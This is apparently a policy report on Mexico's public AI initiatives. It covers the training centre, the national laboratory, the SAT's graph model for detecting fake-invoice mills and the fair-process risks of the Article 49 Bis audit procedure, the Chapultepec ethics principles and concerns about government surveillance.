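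Sovereignty is the hardest reason to judge because people use the word loosely. The National AI Plan defines technological sovereignty as a collective ability to direct innovation towards the public interest. Jorge Alberto Hidalgo Toledo's El Economista column *México no puede comprar soberanía en IA* (2026) offers a more practical test, which is how freely a country can still act when prices, suppliers or licences change. A downloaded model does fairly well by that test because its owner can keep using the copy, though the foreign developer may not release the next version. Private Mexican models have a different weakness, which is their reliance on foreign investment. Hidalgo Toledo cites the Canadian think tank CIGI, which found that 162 of 215 investors in Mexican AI start-ups have their headquarters abroad.

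Training a model from scratch would still teach a Mexican team how to do it, and the government would know exactly what text the model had learned from. But the model would probably be weaker. Training ALIA 40B took perhaps a third of the computing that Meta used for its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which anyone could download in 2024.

Adapting an existing model looks like the better choice for now. Mexico could start with ALIA, because Mexican researchers already work at BSC. The government could also pay for a public test of how well models handle Mexican Spanish and Indigenous languages. The test would cost little and would show whether KAL, I'AM or any later model does better than the free alternatives.

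### The National AI Laboratory

Sheinbaum presented plans for a national artificial intelligence laboratory in April 2025. It was meant to bring specialists together to develop scientific strategies of national importance, according to Martinez (2025) in *Sheinbaum presenta proyecto del laboratorio nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*. Rodriguez Cortes recalls that she promised the laboratory "by October".

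In September Sheinbaum spoke more cautiously, and Global Media reported that she might present the initiative in October. At a rally in early October marking her first year in office, she included the laboratory in a wider plan for Mexican technology, alongside electric vehicles, semiconductors, satellites and drones (Reuters, 2025), but there was no launch that month.

On 6 November, Sheinbaum opened the AI training centre in Tláhuac, a borough in the south-east of Mexico City. Vocero reports that Clara Brugada, the head of the city government, spoke about the National AI Laboratory in her speech there. The plan for the laboratory may have turned into the training centre, or the centre may at least be the first part of the laboratory to open.

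It has mostly dropped out of official statements since then. In July 2026 Ruiz, the science minister, named the national computing cluster and Coatlicue as the government's initiatives in this area, according to Secihti (2026). The following month she set out four principles for AI in science:

- Public, shared computing infrastructure.
- Responsible management of data.
- Scientific validation of results.
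- Communities of people who can use the tools and judge their limits.

She added that Mexico needs its own capacity to use, evaluate and develop AI (Secihti, 2026). The cluster covers the first principle, but the third would need people whose job is to test models, and a laboratory could employ them. As of December 2026, the laboratory has no known site, director or budget.

### The public AI training centre

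The Centro Público de Formación en Inteligencia Artificial is a free school that the agency runs with the education and science ministries, INFOTEC and public technical colleges. Riviera Maya News' *Mexico’s AI push* reports that it started with 10,000 in-person students and planned to add free online courses later. It teaches AI, data analysis, cloud computing, cybersecurity and Java programming. Merino wanted it to become the largest public AI school in the Americas, with about 25,000 graduates a year.

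By September 2026 the agency had reported 5,771 certified students, according to Hidalgo Toledo. If they all came from the first intake, about 58% of those who started had finished. That is a good rate for a free course, since most people who sign up for free online courses never finish. But the total is less than a quarter of the annual target.

The second intake began in October 2026, and published figures for its size differ. Almomento's *Centro Público de Formación en IA reúne a estudiantes y empresas* (2026) gives 23,000 students. Gómez (2026), in *Apuestan por certificar al año a 25 mil en IA*, reports almost 32,000 enrolled, of whom 20,000 were still active, but applies the enrolment figure to the second intake in one place and to the whole programme in another. It more likely covers the whole programme, because the first 10,000 students and the new 23,000 add up to about 33,000, and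 the second intake had only 30,000 places.

Merino told reporters in October that he hoped to reach 25,000 certificates in this first year, or come as close as possible. To do so by the end of December, the centre would have to certify about 19,000 more people, nearly all its active students, so it will almost certainly miss the target. The agency's longer-term goal of 90,000 certificates by 2030 works out at about 18,000 a year from 2026, well below the original 25,000. A third intake was due to start in January 2027.

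Students can now choose from 20 courses, with certificates from technology companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division AWS, Nvidia and Oracle. The companies' involvement probably helps graduates find work, because employers recognise the names, and it saves the government the cost of writing every course itself. Hidalgo Toledo accepts that a middle-income country needs such partners, but he asks what graduates would still know if they lost access to the companies' platforms. He also wants to know how many have found jobs, how much their incomes have risen and how many build technology as well as operate it.

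The subjects suggest that most graduates will operate it. Many employers want cloud administration and Java skills, but a team that trains language models needs people with several years of mathematics, machine learning and work on large computers. The postdoctoral posts in Barcelona are much closer to that kind of training, but they take far fewer people.

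## How the federal government uses AI, and the principles it has adopted

The tax authority (SAT) has the most developed federal AI project, a system that searches networks of invoices for companies that sell fake invoices. Projects on social security appointments and weather forecasts are still in development with the Barcelona centre. In January 2026 the agency and Secihti presented the Chapultepec Principles, ten non-binding principles for using AI.

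The federal government's use of AI remains limited, according to Rodolfo Hernández Espinosa, a finance ministry official. In 2026 slides for gLOCAL Evaluation Week, a series of events on evaluating public policy, he also said that Mexico still needed a coordinated national strategy.

| Project | Data | Intended result | Who acts on it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT graph model | Invoices and lists of suspected sellers of fake ones | Suspicious companies and networks | SAT auditors | In use |
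| Barcelona invoice project | Invoices | Likely sellers of fake invoices | SAT | In development |
| IMSS appointments | Not specified | Better scheduling | Probably IMSS clinics | In development |
| Weather | More than 76 years of records | Better forecasts | National weather service | In development |

### How invoices reveal a shell company

Mexican taxpayers must issue a digital invoice, known as a CFDI, for every taxable sale. A *facturera*, or invoice mill, sells invoices for goods and services that nobody supplied. A company that buys a fake 1-million-peso invoice can cut its income tax by 300,000 pesos, at the 30% corporate rate, and claim 160,000 pesos in value added tax (VAT).

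A single fake invoice can look normal, but the pattern of invoices around it is harder to hide. Suppose a builder buys "consulting" from shell company A. A now has income on paper, so it buys an invoice from shell company B to claim as an expense and avoid tax. B does the same with C, and C buys from A. The invoices now form a loop, although no one has done any work.

Ordinary network analysis can treat each taxpayer as a point and each invoice as an arrow, then look for groups in which the arrows lead from any member to any other. A machine learning program is instead trained on companies that the SAT has already caught, and scores other companies by how closely they resemble them.

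*Identifying tax evasion in Mexico with tools from network science* (Zumaya, Guerrero and colleagues, 2021) tried both approaches on anonymised invoices from 2015 to 2018. About 7.6 million taxpayers had issued at least one invoice, and the authorities had already identified 8,570 as confirmed or alleged invoice mills. Loops between the mills and their clients were unusually common.

A loop is weak evidence by itself, because honest companies also buy from each other in circles. The largest connected group in the 2015 data had 635,588 taxpayers, even after the researchers kept only invoices of the sizes typical of known mills. They therefore also counted the known mills within two steps of each taxpayer, and for some taxpayers found more than 100 in a single month.

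The researchers trained two programs to score taxpayers from 0 to 1. One was a neural network that processed each company's invoices in sequence, and the other was a "random forest", which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. In one test on 500 confirmed mills and 500 other taxpayers, the neural network flagged 448 of the mills and 84 of the others. Some of those 84 may have been mills that the SAT had missed.

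Nationwide, the neural network flagged 149,921 taxpayers and the random forest flagged 128,227, but only 43,650 appeared on both lists. Each program did not flag about 70% of the taxpayers on the other's list. The researchers then narrowed the list using closeness to known mills, and estimated that about 10,000 taxpayers were responsible for roughly $10 billion a year in undetected evasion.

This kind of search is difficult because only a small share of companies are guilty. A program that wrongly flagged just 1% of honest taxpayers would produce about 76,000 false positives, several times the number of taxpayers on the researchers' final list. Because it learned from past cases, it would also tend to find the kinds of fraud that the SAT already knew about, a bias that Zumaya and colleagues acknowledge.

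### From research to tax audits

This research was directly linked to the SAT, the tax authority. C3 UNAM, the national university's centre for complexity science, reports that researchers did a network analysis for the SAT, which published it on its website. They estimated the evasion at about 60 billion pesos a year, roughly $3 billion at the time. The report's title refers only to VAT, which may explain why its estimate is so much lower than $10 billion. In 2020, according to C3 UNAM, the team began a second study for the SAT, using graph neural networks to study which economic sectors evade most.

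The SAT later planned to use these methods itself. Its 2024 plan, on the Gobierno de México website, included graph analysis and machine learning to classify risky taxpayers and find front companies. Ana María Ibarra Olguín's *IA vs. factureras* (El Financiero, 2026) describes a tool the SAT had by September 2026, the *Modelo de Grafos contra factureras*, which maps direct and indirect links between companies. The SAT uses the results to guide its audits. It isn't clear how much of the tool is machine learning and how much is a search for loops.

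Some published results predate the graph model. The finance ministry, SHCP, reported on an operation in October 2019 in which the authorities froze the bank accounts of 135 people and companies connected to a sample of 10 firms. The SAT then reviewed these 145 cases, which involved 50 billion pesos in invoices, and blocked the digital seals that 92 of them needed to issue invoices. These numbers measure enforcement, but to judge the graph model one would need to know what share of the companies it flags turn out to be honest.

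The Barcelona project is a separate effort. Jorge Luis Pérez, the agency's infrastructure chief, said that Coatlicue would process 41 billion invoices. Vazquez reports that conventional computers cannot handle the job, which seems exaggerated. At 100 bytes each, enough for the seller, buyer, date and amounts, the invoices would take up about 4 terabytes, which fits on a few large servers. Coatlicue would help more with training complex models on the full text of the invoices, or with rerunning the models every day.

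### What a false match would cost

An honest company has much more to lose from a false match since Congress changed the tax code in November 2025. Under the new Article 49 Bis, which the Diario Oficial de la Federación published, a case goes as follows:

1. The SAT delivers an inspection order that gives its reason for suspecting fake invoices. The company must stop issuing invoices immediately.
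2. The company can present evidence during the inspection or in the five working days after it.
3. The SAT then has 15 working days to rule, and the whole procedure may last no more than 24.
4. If the company loses, its invoices have no tax effect for anyone, and the SAT publishes its name.
5. Its customers have 30 calendar days from publication in the federal gazette to give up the tax benefits they claimed. The SAT suspends the invoicing of those who don't.

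For an honest company with sales of 2 million pesos a month, a full 24-day procedure would delay invoices for about 2.3 million pesos, and many business customers won't pay without an invoice. *SAT activa la fiscalización exprés contra CFDI falsos* (Hernández Mora, 2026) warns that the suspension can also disrupt payroll and cash flow. If the SAT accepts the company's evidence, it lifts the suspension, but some customers may have gone elsewhere by then.

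The evidence may be hard to assemble in five days. Hernández Mora says contracts, invoices and bank transfers may not be enough, because the company has to show that it had the staff, equipment and capacity to do the work. A two-person consultancy that gives advice by phone has much less to show than a factory with machines, and on paper it looks rather like a shell company.

An empty office is even riskier. If the inspectors find nobody at the registered address, they notify the company through its online tax mailbox or a public notice and return within three working days. If they still can't carry out the inspection, the SAT can rule the invoices false without further steps. A company that moved and forgot to update its address could lose its case this way.

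Customers of a wrongly accused company have fewer protections than before. Under the older procedure, in Article 69-B, they could prove that they had received the goods or services. Article 49 Bis requires them to reverse the tax benefit and does not expressly allow them to offer this proof instead.

Before the ruling, the company can defend itself only by presenting evidence to the SAT, the authority that accused it. Afterwards, it should be able to use the general remedies in Mexican tax law, which are an administrative appeal to the SAT and a lawsuit in the federal administrative court. Either can take months, so a company that can't invoice may go out of business before it wins, unless a court lets it invoice again in the meantime.

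The graph model cannot close a company by itself, because SAT officials must issue the order, carry out the inspection and make the ruling. But the suspension starts before the company can respond. If an official relies on a high score to justify the order, a statistical error can stop a business from invoicing before anyone has inspected it.

The SAT published its first three rulings under the article on 10 July 2026, so the procedure is in use. The rulings do not show whether the graph model selected any of the three companies.

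### Appointments, weather and smaller projects

The IMSS project aims to improve appointment scheduling. Merino mentioned it in June 2026, according to Secihti, but gave no details of the data or method. Scheduling systems usually forecast how many patients will turn up and use mathematical optimisation to assign patients to doctors and times. The forecast may use machine learning, while the optimisation is a much older technique.

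Such a system could shorten queues without making any medical decisions. It could also treat some patients unfairly. If it double-books the slots of people who often miss appointments, those who live far away or can't easily leave work will probably wait longest.

The weather project is further along. Mexico News Daily reports that researchers in Barcelona are already standardising Mexico's records, which would take weeks on ordinary machines. Over 76 years, stations move and instruments change, so researchers have to make old and new readings comparable before any model can use them.

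Much of this work may not be AI. Traditional forecasting simulates the atmosphere with the equations of physics, while newer AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather, and both benefit from clean records. Pérez told Wired that Coatlicue would be used on problems that Mexico already knows how to solve in theory, which sounds more like simulation than AI.

The government also has a hurricane warning system, Apixqui, which is separate from the Barcelona project. *De Coatlicue a Olinia* (Máspormás, 2026) reports Secihti's claim that the system has 30 times as many real-time observations as before and can sometimes give seven days' warning. The official description of Apixqui mentions monitoring and early warning, but not AI.

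Several smaller projects appear in the programme of a June 2025 conference, Secihti's *Foro Interinstitucional de Inteligencia Artificial y Supercómputo* (2025):

- The agency's data intelligence director presented an assistant for government paperwork and services.
- The agency and the customs authority presented "customs intelligence".
- The agency and the tourism ministry presented personalised travel with AI.

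The programme lists only titles and speakers, so it doesn't show that the public or customs officers were using any of these tools. The customs authority sent its director of risk models, which suggests a system that scores shipments for inspection. The agency's speaker on tourism worked on stochastic processes and operations research, the mathematics of chance and efficient planning, so part of that project may only loosely count as AI.

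Some of these ideas later became plans for Coatlicue. Pérez's priorities include customs inspections, virtual assistants and the use of more than 2 million satellite images to detect what crops need, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico is less than 3 years away*.

### The Chapultepec Principles

The agency and Secihti wrote the principles jointly and presented them on 29 January 2026 at the National Museum of Anthropology, in Mexico City's Chapultepec park. Secihti's *Presentan Declaración de ética y buenas prácticas para el uso y desarrollo* (2026) lists ten, which in English come to roughly this:

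1. AI must expand rights and never reduce them.
2. Humans must answer for every decision that AI supports, within clear institutional rules.
3. If nobody can explain a decision, nobody should automate it.
4. AI governance works best when people decide collectively.
5. AI has value only if it improves people's well-being.
6. Before automating something, one must understand whom and what it affects.
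7. Strategic technology must meet the country's needs.
8. AI development requires stronger education and knowledge in Mexico.
9. AI must reflect the country's cultural and linguistic diversity.
10. Data are a public good that needs responsible care.

Hernández Espinosa's slides summarise the principles as transparency, human supervision, explainable decisions and the prevention of bias. The list itself does not include bias or transparency by name, but Secihti describes transparency as one of the declaration's central themes, and Ruiz warned at the presentation that AI could reproduce inequality and create new forms of discrimination.

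The principles are voluntary for ministries, autonomous bodies and companies. A company that the SAT wrongly flagged could quote the third principle in its defence, but could not win a case on it alone. Article 49 Bis is more useful to the company because it creates a legal duty to give a reason for the inspection.

Taking the third principle seriously would affect how the SAT builds its model. An auditor can show a company a loop of invoices and ask it to explain each one. A neural network's output is much harder to explain, and Zumaya and colleagues had to run extra tests to find out which variables most affected their network's output. The SAT could satisfy the principle by using scores only to decide where to look and basing every order on evidence that a person can check.

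The agency could also give the principles some force without a new law. Ministries already need its authorisation to develop software, so it could refuse any AI system that has no named official in charge or no assessment of the people it affects.

Ruiz promoted the principles in July 2026 at a regional meeting of the United Nations initiative AI and Human Development, which Mexico's foreign ministry hosted. The foreign minister, Roberto Velasco Álvarez, said Mexico was ready to address AI's risks through multilateral diplomacy. The UN's deputy secretary-general, Amina J. Mohammed, urged Latin America and the Caribbean to set their own agenda. Secihti's *México impulsa una IA con enfoque humanista, ético y orientado al desarrollo* (2026) reports speeches and calls for cooperation, but no agreement.

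### Surveillance and outside checks

Ibarra Olguín accepts that the SAT's tool could raise more tax and catch more fraud. But in El Financiero she expresses concern about what it means for an algorithm to monitor companies and rate their relationships, and about whether such tools will support or replace human judgement. She argues that the public first needs to know when and why the government uses AI.

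The amount of data the government can access makes this more pressing. The telecoms law covers phone location data, and the tax reform of November 2025 opened another source. Under Article 30-B, digital service companies must give the tax authorities permanent, real-time access to the records that show whether they pay their taxes, and the authorities must sign agreements with the agency for managing the technology or analysing the data. The access covers only tax compliance, but it does not depend on suspicion of a particular company.

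The government responds that it will use its powers narrowly. In its *Plan Maestro 2026* (2026), SAT promises to ask only for strictly necessary information, apply the same criteria in every office and leave compliant taxpayers alone. Pérez has said that the government and Mexican researchers will protect all the data that Coatlicue processes.

These promises are reasonable, but outsiders can't easily check them. The SAT's plan refers to "intelligent" auditing but doesn't mention AI or the graph model. The digital transformation agency helped write the principles and also builds AI tools, so it would be judging its own work if it enforced the principles.

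A public register of algorithms would be an easy first step. The Netherlands has one, in which government bodies describe the systems they use. Mexico's entry for the graph model could list its purpose, its data, the official responsible and the share of flagged companies that auditors later clear. The SAT could publish this without revealing the exact patterns that trigger an audit, which it has good reason to keep from invoice mills.
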